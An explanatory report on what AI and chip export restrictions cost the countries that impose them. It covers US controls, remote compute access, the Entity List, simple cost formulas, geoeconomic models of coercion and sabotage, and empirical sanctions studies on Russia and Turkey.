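# What AI export restrictions cost the countries that impose them

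## What is restricted and what counts as a cost

AI export restrictions are government measures that stop some or all foreigners from buying the means to build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the evidence on them comes from the United States. The US Commerce Department has widened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines unevenly but steadily since October 2022 to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

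In research on restrictions, the "sender" is the country that imposes one, and the "target" is the country, company or person it is aimed at. The sender's own companies lose customers, who may buy from a seller in a third country instead. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the American controls on commercial technology, officials may use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" (quoted in Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). But Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found no systematic evidence on how the controls balance economic losses against security gains.

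The sender cost of a restriction is what the country that imposes it loses, compared with what would have happened without it. This measure leaves out the benefits, so a restriction can have a high sender cost and still be worthwhile if it improves security enough.

### What a government can withhold

Chips are the simplest case because someone has to ship them. Before selling a chip abroad, the exporter checks who the buyer is and looks up the chip on the Commerce Control List, the US register of commercial goods with possible military uses. If the rules require a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the system and can block the sale by refusing a licence.

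Chipmaking machines go through the same procedure, but many come from outside the United States. The United States controls those through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to certain goods made abroad with American software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. According to Cremean, the United States used the rule to stop ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon, from selling equipment to the Chinese electronics company Huawei. But Crosignani and colleagues report that targeted Chinese firms still managed to buy more ASML machines for several years, until the Dutch government, under American pressure, restricted the sales itself.

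Customers can also rent compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, without importing the chips. They send code and data to a data centre over the internet and get the results back. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, allegedly gained access to 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies from accessing export-controlled American chips*.

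Export law is poorly suited to rented computing power. *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* defines an export mainly as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, and a rented chip does not move. Cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would redefine exports to include remote access, but it needs the Senate's approval and the President's signature. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues that a fix has to cover data centres in the United States as well as those abroad, because Chinese firms shut out of one group could rent from the other. Meanwhile, BIS has regulated the chips themselves. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access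 to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply significant compute to companies based in China.

Access to a model is even less like a shipment. The provider runs the model on computers it controls, and the customer logs in or connects software through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The provider can stop the service by closing accounts, refusing connections from certain places, or switching the model off, but it is hard for the provider to know who is using the model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that requests may come from a company's internal tools or from autonomous agents, so a foreign employee can use a model without logging in to it.

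None of this works for an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies.

### Controls, sanctions, tariffs and refusals

An export control is a legal rule that bans the supply of specified goods, software, technology or services to foreigners, or requires a licence for it. A tariff taxes imports, so it first affects buyers in the country that imposes it, whereas an export control reduces sales by that country's firms.

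Sanctions are more similar to export controls. In the United States the Treasury runs them, freezing assets, banning trade and barring travel. In Cremean's comparison, the Treasury looks mainly at who the parties to a transaction are, while the Commerce Department looks mainly at the item. Crosignani and colleagues describe sanctions as a penalty for military aggression and export controls as a way to keep a technological lead. They add that governments have often sanctioned small countries, or a few organisations with little business abroad, so the sanctioning country's own firms had little to lose. One study they cite found that sanctions did German companies little harm, but this is weak evidence about American chip companies because China is a major customer.

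A company can also choose to refuse foreign customers by stating in its terms that it does not serve certain countries or owners. Users lose access whether the company or a government imposes the restriction, and the term "AI service restriction" covers both cases, but the costs are counted differently. A company that refuses by choice has presumably weighed the lost revenue against the risk, and it can change its mind. If it had already left a country, a later government order against that country costs it nothing extra, since it had no sales there to lose. If a company withdraws because it expects an order, or fears breaking one by accident, the withdrawal is formally voluntary, but the loss counts as a cost of the rule because the company would otherwise have kept those customers.

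### The Entity List and deemed exports

Many American controls apply to named organisations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations to which nobody may supply controlled items without a licence. BIS first published the list in 1997 to keep goods away from programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and has since added organisations for any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025), the licence requirement varies from one listed organisation to the next, and BIS most often starts from a presumption that it will refuse. Dealings that don't require a licence remain legal, although BIS regards every transaction with a listed organisation as a "Red Flag".

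Much of the cost to lawful business arises where it is unclear whom a listing covers. A listing covers a company's branches but does not automatically cover its separately incorporated subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to bring in affiliates of certain listed organisations, then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. If an address differs from a listed one only in spelling or room number, and the exporter cannot be confident that the two are different, BIS tells the exporter to treat them as the same. A careful company will therefore turn away some buyers who have no connection to any listed firm.

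US law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country of nationality. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* lists the exceptions: permanent residents, people with protected status such as refugees, and fundamental research that scientists ordinarily publish. Goods are treated differently. An employee of a listed Chinese firm who visits California may buy a controlled device there as long as the seller does not know that the visitor plans to take it abroad, but giving the same visitor controlled source code may require a licence.

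Restrictions that cover foreign nationals inside the country matter to AI companies because they employ many foreign engineers. Greenberg Traurig reports that the June 2026 order under which Anthropic suspended two of its models covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

### What the sender can lose

The possible losses go well beyond the sales that a rule forbids:

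- Forbidden sales: after the Commerce Department listed Huawei in May 2019, its American suppliers needed licences that they could expect BIS to refuse.
- Lawful sales lost through overcompliance, which means giving up permitted business because it is hard to separate from what the law forbids: Crosignani and colleagues found that affected American suppliers ended 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that the controls did not target.
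- Compliance work: BIS fined the delivery company FedEx over packages with controlled contents, without having to show that FedEx knew what was in them, and the courts rejected FedEx's challenge, as Cremean relates.
- Lost trust among other foreign buyers: a manufacturer in an allied country may choose a non-American machine so that American rules do not follow its own products, a danger that Cremean also raises.
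- Retaliation: a target can withhold goods of its own, such as the gallium, germanium and antimony that China in 2024 barred in principle from export to the United States, a ban that it has suspended until 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).
- Stronger rivals later: targeted Chinese firms took on new Chinese suppliers, Crosignani and colleagues found, and those orders help to pay for the suppliers' next products.

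The last loss depends on foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get a comparable product from suppliers outside the sender's control. If there is one, the cut-off buyer can switch to it, which economists call substitution. The entries on the list also overlap. A rival that has grown by filling the target's orders may then win the sender's customers in third countries, and an estimate that adds the rival's gain to those lost sales counts the same money twice.

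### Whose loss, and a loss of what

Companies usually state their losses as lost revenue, which is a poor guide to lost profit. Suppose a chip designer would have sold $110 million of chips this year without a restriction, but sells $100 million with it. For every dollar of sales, it spends 40 cents on manufacturing, packaging and other costs that vary with output. It also spends $46 million on research, offices and other costs that stay the same however much it sells.

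The missing $10 million of revenue would have left $6 million after variable costs. Economists call this remainder the contribution margin, and it pays for research. Profit is $14 million instead of $20 million, a 30% shortfall, while revenue is 9% short. If the designer had found other buyers for $4 million of the lost sales at the same price, it would have regained $2.4 million of the $6 million, a recovery rate of 40%.

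Crosignani and colleagues found the same pattern in real companies. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%, while their earnings before interest and taxes fell by a quarter of the average.

The nation's loss also differs from the company's. If the designer drops a lawful customer out of caution and another American firm takes the order, the designer loses money but the country does not. Foreign shareholders may also bear part of a company's loss. But the nation's loss also includes costs that do not appear in the company's profit, such as those borne by a worker who loses a job or a treasury that collects less tax. Crosignani and colleagues, whose own results concern firms, cite theoretical work in which a restriction destroys value for domestic companies but still leaves the country better off.

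### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Nobody can observe the $110 million in the example, because it is what the designer would have sold without the restriction. A method called difference-in-differences estimates the loss by comparing the designer with similar firms. Suppose the designer also sold $100 million the year before, while similar chip designers with no listed customers grew from $100 million to $110 million. The designer would probably have grown with them, so its change (zero) minus theirs (plus $10 million) gives an estimated loss of $10 million. Comparing only the designer's own sales in the two years would show no loss.

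The estimates depend on the unaffected firms being a fair comparison. Crosignani and colleagues compared suppliers of listed Chinese firms with other American exporters to China in the same industry and size group, from three years before a listing to three years after. They also checked that the two groups' ties with Chinese customers had not begun to diverge before the listing, which would have suggested another cause.

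The comparison can still misstate the cost to the country as a whole. If the unaffected firms grew partly by taking over orders that the affected firms gave up, the method counts both the loss and the gain as damage and overstates the total. If the unaffected firms also became nervous about selling to China, it understates the total. Three years is also too short to measure losses to a foreign competitor that takes eight years to become a serious threat.

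An event study uses share prices, which respond within days. The researcher uses an earlier period to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and from that predicts how they should have moved around the announcement. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one. If the invented designer's shares should have risen 1% with the market on the day its customer joined the Entity List, but they fell 2%, the abnormal return is minus 3%. Crosignani and colleagues added up the abnormal returns from ten days before each announcement to twenty days after, and found an average total of minus 2.5%.

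A share price reflects what investors expect of all future profits, so it can capture losses that build too slowly to appear in three years of accounts. If investors saw the listing coming, however, part of the fall happened before the period the researcher measured. If they misjudged how quickly Chinese suppliers would catch up, the estimate contains the same mistake. The method also cannot be used for companies whose shares do not trade.

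## Economic models of when a restriction hurts its sender

A seller can make a first estimate of what a restriction costs it each year with a short formula:

C = m × R × (1 − r)

R is the revenue that the restriction blocks, m is the contribution margin as a share of that revenue, and r is the recovery rate.

A hypothetical AI company loses $3 billion of foreign sales a year to a restriction. It keeps 60 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for the servers that run its models, so m is 60%. If it recovers none of the lost margin from other customers, the restriction costs it $1.8 billion a year. If it recovers 80%, the cost is $0.36 billion.

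### Scarce and idle capacity

When an AI company has more demand than servers, it keeps some customers waiting or limits how much they can use. A ban on foreign customers frees servers for the remaining customers. In the example, suppose the waiting customers take all the freed capacity but pay 12% less than the foreign customers did. The company then earns $2.64 billion instead of $3 billion. Its server costs stay the same, so it loses only the $0.36 billion discount, which is the 80% recovery case.

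The company can also give the freed servers to its own researchers. That brings in no revenue, so the company recovers only the servers' research value minus their cost. The servers in the example cost $1.2 billion a year. If computing power is so scarce that the company would have paid $2.1 billion for the same capacity, it recovers $0.9 billion, half of the lost margin. If the capacity is worth exactly what it costs, the company recovers nothing.

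A company with idle servers loses more. Its other customers already buy as much as they want at the going price, so the ban only adds more idle servers, and r is close to zero. The loss may exceed $1.8 billion, because that figure assumes the company stops paying for servers it no longer needs. If it has signed a long contract for them, it still owes the $1.2 billion and loses the full $3 billion.

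During a server shortage, a company can recover revenue lost from foreign customers by selling to others who were waiting, but a high recovery rate may not last. Once the company can build or rent enough servers to end the shortage, it could have served both groups, so sales to the waiting customers no longer make up for the lost foreign sales. The recovery rate from a year of shortage is therefore a poor guide to the next five years.

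Software that customers run on their own machines is different, because a copy costs almost nothing to make and selling to one buyer never leaves less for another. If the invented company sold $3 billion of licences for such software at a 95% margin, a ban would cost it $2.85 billion and free up no supply for other buyers.

Chips made to order fall between these cases. If the designer orders a batch from the factory only after the customer commits, and the order is then blocked before production, the designer avoids the manufacturing cost but has no chips to sell elsewhere. When factory time is short, the designer can use its reserved slots to make chips for another buyer, so recovery is high again. If the factory has already made chips to one customer's specification, the designer may have to scrap them.

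### Losses that build up over time

The formula leaves out any effect of this year's lost sales on next year's products. ITIF (2023), a Washington think tank, argues that this effect is large for chips. In its account, losing sales in China keeps American chipmakers' costs higher than they would otherwise be and leaves less profit for research, while Chinese makers gain the scale to charge less.

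The cost per chip depends on scale because so much of the spending comes before the first sale. Zhuo and Tiew report in *Industrial Policy and High-Tech Manufacturing* that building and equipping a leading-edge chip plant cost less than $1 billion before the 2000s and costs over $10 billion in the 2020s. If a $10 billion plant makes 100 million chips in its lifetime, it adds $100 to the cost of each. If it makes 80 million, it adds $125. Training an AI model is a similar expense, since the developer pays the same amount however many customers use the model.

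A smaller market may also make research less attractive. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, refers to "a mountain of economic evidence" that companies' research spending depends largely on the size of their market. The article treats export controls as a tax on the firms that the United States relies on for its technological lead.

Producers also learn by producing, and a restriction may slow that learning. There is less evidence for this than its popularity suggests. The slides *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors* report no rigorous evidence on learning in chipmaking since a 1994 study by Irwin and Klenow, which covered memory chips, and the industry has changed a great deal since then. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) describes learning in the sector only as "potentially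 significant". An AI company learns from its users' complaints and failed requests. A company with hundreds of millions of users elsewhere probably loses little of this learning by leaving one country, unless the users there do different work or write in a language that few others use.

The effect on rivals could be much larger. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) describes policymakers' hope that subsidies, or perhaps even short-term protection from imports, will give local chipmakers a lasting advantage. A ban on chip exports to a country protects that country's chipmakers in much the same way, at the expense of the sender's companies.

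A small yearly loss can then outweigh a large one-off loss. Suppose one restriction forces the invented company to write off a $4 billion data centre. Another costs it only $0.36 billion a year for five years, but its former customers' money pays for a new competitor. In years six to fifteen, that competitor takes $1 billion a year of margin from the company in other markets. At a discount rate of 8%, which makes a dollar due next year worth about 93 cents today, the five years of lost sales come to $1.4 billion and the later losses to $4.6 billion, for a total of $6 billion, or 50% more than the write-off.

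This result depends on the ban having created the competitor. If the competitor would have arrived in the ninth year anyway, the ban caused only three years of its competition, and the total drops to $3.2 billion, which is less than the write-off. If nobody knows whether the competitor would have arrived anyway, the small yearly loss is worse only if the ban raised the chance of its arrival by at least 56 percentage points.

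A stronger foreign rival can also benefit the sender's consumers, who may get cheaper goods. Ju, Ma and colleagues, in *Trade wars and industrial policy competitions*, added scale economies to a model of trade between the United States and China. Under their main assumptions, China's "Made in China 2025" subsidies tended to make both countries better off. They studied subsidies, however, and a ban also costs the sender the profits from the trade it ends.

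### What a threat can achieve

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, models what governments can get from foreigners by threatening to cut them off. In the model, a "hegemon" is a country, such as the United States or China, that can coordinate threats across many industries. It demands a concession from a foreign firm or government, for example that it stop buying equipment from Huawei. The target gives in only if obeying would hurt it less than losing access. The hegemon can therefore demand no more than the target stands to lose, but it can raise that limit by threatening to withdraw several things at once, such as chips and dollar banking.

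A threat not to sell works only if the target has no good substitute. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger give the example of ASML's lithography machines, which are a source of power over China only as long as China cannot buy or build a close substitute. Targets that expect a threat will also prepare for it, which weakens the threat before anyone makes it.

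The relation between market share and power is steep. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, consider a hegemon that supplies a share ω of a country's imports of some input. If it withdraws, the price of the imported bundle is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily buyers can swap one supplier's version for another's. The paper uses 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services. A hegemon that controls 95% of a target's imports of goods can raise their price by 82%, but one that controls 85% can raise it by only 46%. For financial services, the price rises 47-fold at 95% and 11-fold at 85%. A target that finds another supplier for a tenth of its imports therefore escapes much of the pressure. The paper gives no estimate of σ for AI models, and any estimate of how much power AI restrictions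 give would depend heavily on that value.

A hegemon can lose this power by using it. In the simplest version of the model, other countries expect the hegemon to take everything they gain from its services, so each bans those services and subsidises a domestic version, leaving the hegemon with no power. If the hegemon can commit to taking only a small share of foreign firms' profits, other countries keep buying and both sides are better off. The paper describes the complete break as an extreme case, since it requires governments to anticipate the coercion and have a domestic alternative. But where those conditions hold even partly, a sender with a reputation for cutting customers off can lose sales in countries it has never restricted.

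The cost C does not appear in this model. The hegemon threatens one firm among countless identical ones, so cutting that firm off would cost the hegemon nothing, and the firm complies anyway. But a ban on all customers in a country the size of China costs the sender those sales, and once the sender has carried out the threat, it has less left to bargain with.

### Selling chips to a rival

*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) comes closer to the actual dispute over chips. In its model, two hegemons sell each other inputs, such as advanced chips, and use them to make products, such as AI, that they sell to the rest of the world. Each hegemon first decides how heavily to tax its chip exports to the other. Each then makes demands on third countries and threatens to withdraw its AI if they refuse. Finally, all countries produce and trade.

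Selling fewer chips to the rival costs the sender profits. It also makes the rival's AI more expensive, which leaves third countries with a worse alternative if the sender cuts them off, so the sender can ask more of them. Leaving out the rival's reaction, a slight increase in the export tax t changes the sender's welfare by

y − t / (κ − ξ) + κT / (κ − ξ)

The rival's AI output, y, determines how many chips it buys. As the rival's allies buy more AI, the value to them of each additional unit falls at rate κ. As the rival produces more, its unit cost falls at rate ξ. If the sender cut off third countries, they would use an additional amount, T, of the rival's AI.

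The first two terms compare the higher price of the chips that the rival still buys with the sales lost to the tax. The last term is the gain in power. If third countries see the two hegemons' AI as close substitutes, T is positive and the sender restricts chip sales more than it would for profit alone. The case for restriction is also stronger if third countries gain a lot from the sender's AI, because they then have more to lose. If they use the two hegemons' AI for different purposes, the sender does better by selling chips to its rival.

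In this model, even if the sender gains no power, it benefits from a small export tax because the tax lets it charge more, as a monopolist would. Refusing an export licence does not have this benefit, because it earns nothing.

Some of the model's other assumptions also favour restriction. Each country has a fixed stock of chips and only AI products have economies of scale, so the sender's chip industry never becomes less efficient by selling less. That excludes ITIF's main objection, although the paper's introduction mentions that sales to China might help the American industry to scale up. The rival also needs the sender's chips in fixed proportion to its AI output and cannot replace them with its own. If it could, the restriction would raise the price of its AI by less, while the sender would still lose the chip sales. Finally, the sender has to turn its power over third countries into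 payments or concessions that it values, or it loses the profits without gaining anything in return.

### When weakening foreign producers pays

Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024), in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, found a case in which the sender gains without making threats. They use "sabotage" to mean any policy that lowers foreign productivity, such as denying a country chipmaking machines. Their model has two countries, and in its basic form each good comes from whichever country makes it more cheaply.

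A little sabotage always hurts the country that carries it out. Foreigners can still make the good more cheaply than that country can, so its buyers keep importing it, but at a higher price. If the sabotage is severe enough that foreigners can no longer compete, production moves to the sender. This raises demand for the sender's workers and increases their wages relative to foreign wages, which makes its other imports more affordable. But the sender now makes the good at a higher cost than foreigners did before the sabotage.

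For two countries of equal size, the net gain on each unit of production that moves is roughly

2 / (1 + θ) − ln(home cost / foreign cost)

The trade elasticity, θ, measures how strongly trade responds to differences in cost. If θ is 4, the first term is 0.4, so sabotage benefits the sender only if its costs are less than about 49% higher than the foreigners'.

For semiconductors, Liu and colleagues use a fuller version in which buyers want both home and foreign chips. Chips make up 0.5% of American consumption, the United States imports 57% of its chips, and the elasticity of substitution between home and foreign chips is 3.22. Their formula with these inputs gives the following changes for every $1,000 of American real income:

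| Share of US chip imports that home production replaces | θ = 2 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | −$0.30 | −$0.67 |
| All | +$1.87 | +$0.20 |

The United States breaks even when domestic production replaces about 70% of its chip imports if θ is 2, or about 97% if θ is 4.

These figures give little support to controls aimed at one country, because "foreign" in the calculation means every country outside the United States, including allies that make chips. China has 22% of the world semiconductor market, according to a figure Liu and colleagues cite. Even if the United States shut down every Chinese chip plant, it would probably fall well short of the break-even point, since producers in other countries could take over much of the business.

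The model also leaves out the loss that American exporters complain about. Competition pushes every price down to cost, so sellers earn no margin, and m and C are both zero. A chip designer that loses its Chinese customers therefore loses no profit. The model assumes that foreigners do not retaliate and that the sabotage itself is free. Retaliation or enforcement costs would reduce the already small gains, and could easily eliminate them at the higher trade elasticity.

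Nobody in the model learns from experience either. Liu and colleagues point out that learning would strengthen the case for sabotage, presumably because the sender's producers would improve as production moved to them. But learning could also weaken the case, because the target's own chipmakers would gain experience if they got the orders that the sender's companies had to refuse.

The basic model gives a different answer for a product that the sender already exports. Making foreigners worse at producing it changes nothing, because they were already uncompetitive. The danger to the sender is that foreigners improve enough to take over the export, a possibility that goes back to earlier work by Gomory and Baumol and by Samuelson. If American companies already supply most of the foreign demand for advanced AI models, this is the relevant case, and a restriction benefits the sender economically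 only if it delays the rival. A ban on chip exports may do that by limiting the rival's computing power, though it also sends customers to the rival's chipmakers. A ban on access to a finished AI model also sends customers to the rival but does not reduce its supply of chips, so it would delay the rival only by depriving its engineers of a tool that they cannot replace.

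## What sanctions studies find about lost trade

Economists have long used trade records to estimate what sanctions cost the countries that impose them. In a widely cited estimate from a 1997 paper, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues at the Institute for International Economics concluded that sanctions had cost the United States $15 billion to $19 billion in goods exports in 1995, about 2% of everything it sold abroad. The loss of national income was only about $1 billion, or less than 0.02%, according to Farmer's *The Domestic Costs of Sanctions on Foreign Commerce* (1999), a review for the Congressional Budget Office.

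### Estimates for the whole economy

Hufbauer and colleagues used a gravity model, in which trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. They fitted the model to American goods exports to 84 countries and added a measure of how severe the sanctions on each country were. American exports to the 26 countries that were under US sanctions, or had recently been, were $19 billion lower than the model would predict without sanctions. A similar calculation based on the exports of all the rich industrial countries gave $15 billion.

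They estimated the lost income by counting jobs. Each $1 billion of goods exports supported about 13,800 jobs, so $19 billion would have supported about 260,000. They assumed that these workers found other jobs that paid about $4,100 less a year. That comes to roughly $1 billion, or 5 cents for every dollar of lost exports. The calculation covers only wages, not the exporters' lost profits.

Farmer doubts even the export figure. The United States often sanctions countries that buy little from it, because fewer American companies then object. Some of these countries, such as Cuba and North Korea, would buy little from anyone because of their own economic policies. Hufbauer and colleagues may therefore have blamed sanctions for a shortfall in exports that had other causes. The 26 countries took about 5% of American goods exports in 1997, the same share as ten years earlier. But Hufbauer and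 colleagues also left out services, whose exports were then worth about a third as much as goods exports, and this omission would make their estimate too low.

Other estimates differ partly because they count different things. The National Academy of Sciences looked only at high-technology exports in 1987 and found $7.3 billion a year in lost sales, or $17.1 billion including related industries. David Richardson's 1993 figure for all exports was $29 billion. *Friendly fire* (Crozet and Hinz, 2017) cites a later paper by Hufbauer and Oegg that found an effect of about 0.4% of GDP for the sanctions of the 1990s. That is more than twenty times the income loss in the 1997 paper. Much of the gap may come from comparing lost sales with lost income, since the lost exports in the 1997 paper were worth up to 0.3% of national income.

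Sanctions can cost much more if they cover most of a country's trade. Crozet and Hinz also cite three studies of the Embargo Act of 1807, which closed American ports to foreign trade. The studies estimate the loss at 4 to 8% of American GDP.

Farmer estimated the cost of sanctions on larger economies by taking studies of what the United States would gain from freer trade and reversing their results. By his estimate, a trade war with a rich industrial economy would cost 15 to 35 cents of national income in the short term for each dollar of lost exports. For a big emerging economy such as China, he put the cost between 5 and 35 cents. China buys far more today than it did in 1999, so the lowest figures in that range are probably out of date.

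Sanctions can also affect the nation and the industry differently. If the United States acts alone, Farmer expects foreign competitors to take over many of the orders. World trade then shifts to other routes and the national loss is small, but American exporters lose more than they would if their competitors also had to stop selling. If the United States is the only supplier, other governments' participation makes no difference.

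### Losses on goods that nobody banned

In 2014, 37 countries, including the United States, Japan and all members of the European Union, imposed sanctions on Russia over its annexation of Crimea. They stopped selling it arms, goods with military uses and some oil equipment, and they barred five large Russian banks from raising money in Western markets. That August, Russia retaliated by banning many of their food products.

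*Friendly fire* (Crozet and Hinz, 2020), the published version of the study, estimates that by the end of 2015 the sanctioning countries had lost $42 billion in exports, or 0.3% of their total, and Russia had lost $53 billion, or 7.4%. The sanctioning countries therefore bore 44% of the combined loss, although Russia's loss was about 25 times as large in proportion to its exports.

Crozet and Hinz used a more elaborate gravity model, which they fitted to monthly trade among the 37 countries, Russia and the 40 other largest exporters. With simplified symbols, exports from one country to another are

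X = (Y / Ω) × (E / Φ) × φ × e^(βS)

Y is everything the seller exports and E is everything the buyer imports. Ω and Φ adjust for the other partners each could trade with, and φ covers the usual obstacles between the two, such as distance. S is 1 if sanctions apply between them and 0 otherwise, and β measures how much the sanctions reduce trade. If β were −0.15, for example, sanctions would cut trade by 14% before anything else adjusted. Crozet and Hinz estimated the terms from the data, then set S to zero and let each country's production and spending adjust to find what trade would have been without sanctions.

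This method helps separate the effect of sanctions from that of Russia's other economic troubles. The price of oil halved in late 2014 and the rouble collapsed, which would have reduced Russia's imports from all countries even without sanctions. Exports to Russia from countries without sanctions closely followed the model's predictions, while exports from the sanctioning countries fell well below them.

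In the 2017 version of their paper, Crozet and Hinz put the Western loss at $44 billion and found that 91% of it was on goods outside Russia's ban. They had excluded the arms and energy equipment that Western governments restricted, so this 91% was on goods that neither side had banned. They call it "friendly fire" because they trace it to the West's own measures rather than to Russian retaliation.

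The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. Crozet and Hinz's *Collateral Damage*, the first version, estimated a loss of $60.2 billion by June 2015, with 82% of it on goods that Russia had not banned. The later versions cover six more months, but their estimate is almost a third lower.

The countries that joined the sanctions also bore very different shares of the loss, so a government that leads a coalition can leave most of the cost to its allies. In the 2017 version, Germany bore almost 40% of the Western loss, about $727 million a month, and the United States only 0.6%. By comparison, Cheptea estimates in *Russian Food Embargo and the Lost Trade* that Russia's food ban cost the whole European Union €125 million a month.

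### Why lawful trade fell

Crozet and Hinz looked for the cause in the monthly customs records of 5,746 French firms. They compared each firm's exports of a product to Russia with its exports of the same product to 15 other European countries. The fall in the average value of a firm's exports to Russia was:

| Period | Goods that Russia banned in August 2014 | Other goods |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 to February 2014, before any sanctions | 13% (not statistically significant) | 14% |
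| March to July 2014, first Western sanctions | 37% | 19% |
| August to December 2014, wider sanctions and the food ban | 89% | 22% |

Crozet and Hinz found no sign that French consumer goods suffered more than industrial ones, or that famous luxury brands suffered most, as would be expected if Russian shoppers had turned against French products.

Crozet and Hinz found better evidence for trouble with payments. An exporter that does not trust a customer to pay can ask for a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once the exporter has met the terms of the contract. Crozet and Hinz had no data on how French firms were paid, so they used Turkish records to see which products usually rely on such letters. French exports of those products to Russia fell further than exports of other products, and the difference was statistically significant only after Western sanctions began. It was also clearer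 among large exporters, which use letters of credit most.

The sanctions didn't forbid these payments, but they weakened the Russian banks that handled them and left people unsure what was still legal. In December 2014 the European Commission had to publish a note confirming that Europeans could still process payments and issue letters of credit for sanctioned Russian institutions.

"Friendly fire" probably overstates how much of the loss the sanctions caused, because exports of unbanned goods had already fallen 14% before the first sanctions. If the political conflict alone would have kept exports at that level, the sanctions caused only about a third of the later fall. The conflict also became much worse in 2014, which could have frightened exporters even without sanctions. But the early fall might have been temporary, in which case the sanctions explain more of the loss. The evidence on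 letters of credit suggests that the sanctions caused some of it, but doesn't show how much.

Belin and Hanousek also studied these events. According to a column on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, they found that Western restrictions on oil and gas equipment reduced trade by about $1.3 billion, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Russia's food ban reduced trade by about $10.5 billion. They compared the restricted goods with similar unrestricted ones. If sanctions also reduced sales of the unrestricted goods, this method treats that loss as something that would have happened anyway. Crozet and Hinz excluded the restricted equipment and measured trade in other goods, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that a narrow ban may reduce trade in the goods it names by much less than it reduces other trade.

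### How exporters coped

French firms that lost sales in Russia did not make up for them in other export markets in the first few months. Crozet and Hinz compared the August to November 2014 exports of firms that had sold to Russia with those of firms that had not. Among sellers of unbanned goods, the drop in Russian sales would by itself have reduced total exports by 3.5%, but total exports fell by 5.7%. Crozet and Hinz suggest that the loss weakened these firms in their other markets too. The customs records don't show sales within France, so the firms may have made up some of the loss there.

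German firms did better over a longer period. Görg, Jacobs and Meuchelböck (2023), in *Who Is to Suffer?*, combined monthly customs records for most German exports from 2011 to 2019 with annual data on a representative sample of firms. Compared with sales of the same products to other countries, the probability that a firm exported to Russia fell by 13% after August 2014, mainly because fewer firms entered the Russian market, and export growth among firms that continued to sell there dropped by 17 percentage points. Sales of products that no government had restricted also fell.

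Görg and colleagues also found that total sales fell only at firms that had depended heavily on Russia, which suggests that the others found customers elsewhere. Firms whose own products were under sanctions, less than 4% of the exporters in the sample, had sales on average 4.2% lower than firms that did not export to Russia. Their employment was down by 6.4% in 2016, the worst year. By comparison, a study that Görg and colleagues cite found that Russian companies directly targeted by Western sanctions lost about a quarter of their revenue and a third of their staff.

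According to Görg and colleagues, Besedeš and colleagues (2021) found even less damage in Germany. The 2021 study covered financial sanctions against 23 countries between 1999 and 2014 and found no significant effect on the sales or employment of German firms outside the financial sector. The firms did less financial business with the sanctioned countries and more with others.

This finding and Crozet and Hinz's, which attributes much of the lost trade with Russia to financial sanctions, can both hold because Besedeš and colleagues measured the performance of whole firms. A company that sells 2% of its output to a sanctioned country can lose all of that business without a visible change in its total sales. An average over many such companies is also a poor guide to the few that sell half their output there.

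### When the buyer's government imposes the ban

Some exporters lost a market because the country they sold to closed it. After Turkey shot down a Russian fighter jet in November 2015, Russia banned 17 Turkish products, mostly fruit, vegetables and poultry, starting in January 2016. It lifted the ban in stages, finishing in November 2017. In *Shooting down trade*, Aytun, Hinz and Özgüzel (2024) followed all Turkish exporters through the ban and its removal.

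The study uses a triple-difference design, which compares banned products with other products, exports to Russia with exports to other countries, and the months before the ban with the months after. These comparisons help to separate the ban's effect from that of a bad year for Turkish farming or a general slump in Russia.

In 2015, Russia bought 48% of Turkey's exports of the products it later banned, but only 4% of Turkey's other exports. The ban ended these sales to Russia. Exporters diverted some of the goods to former Soviet countries near Russia, but not enough to make up the loss. The more a firm had depended on selling the banned products to Russia, the more the ban reduced its domestic sales, purchases from suppliers and employment. Most of these effects disappeared after Russia lifted the ban, although the affected firms continued to buy less, and from fewer suppliers.

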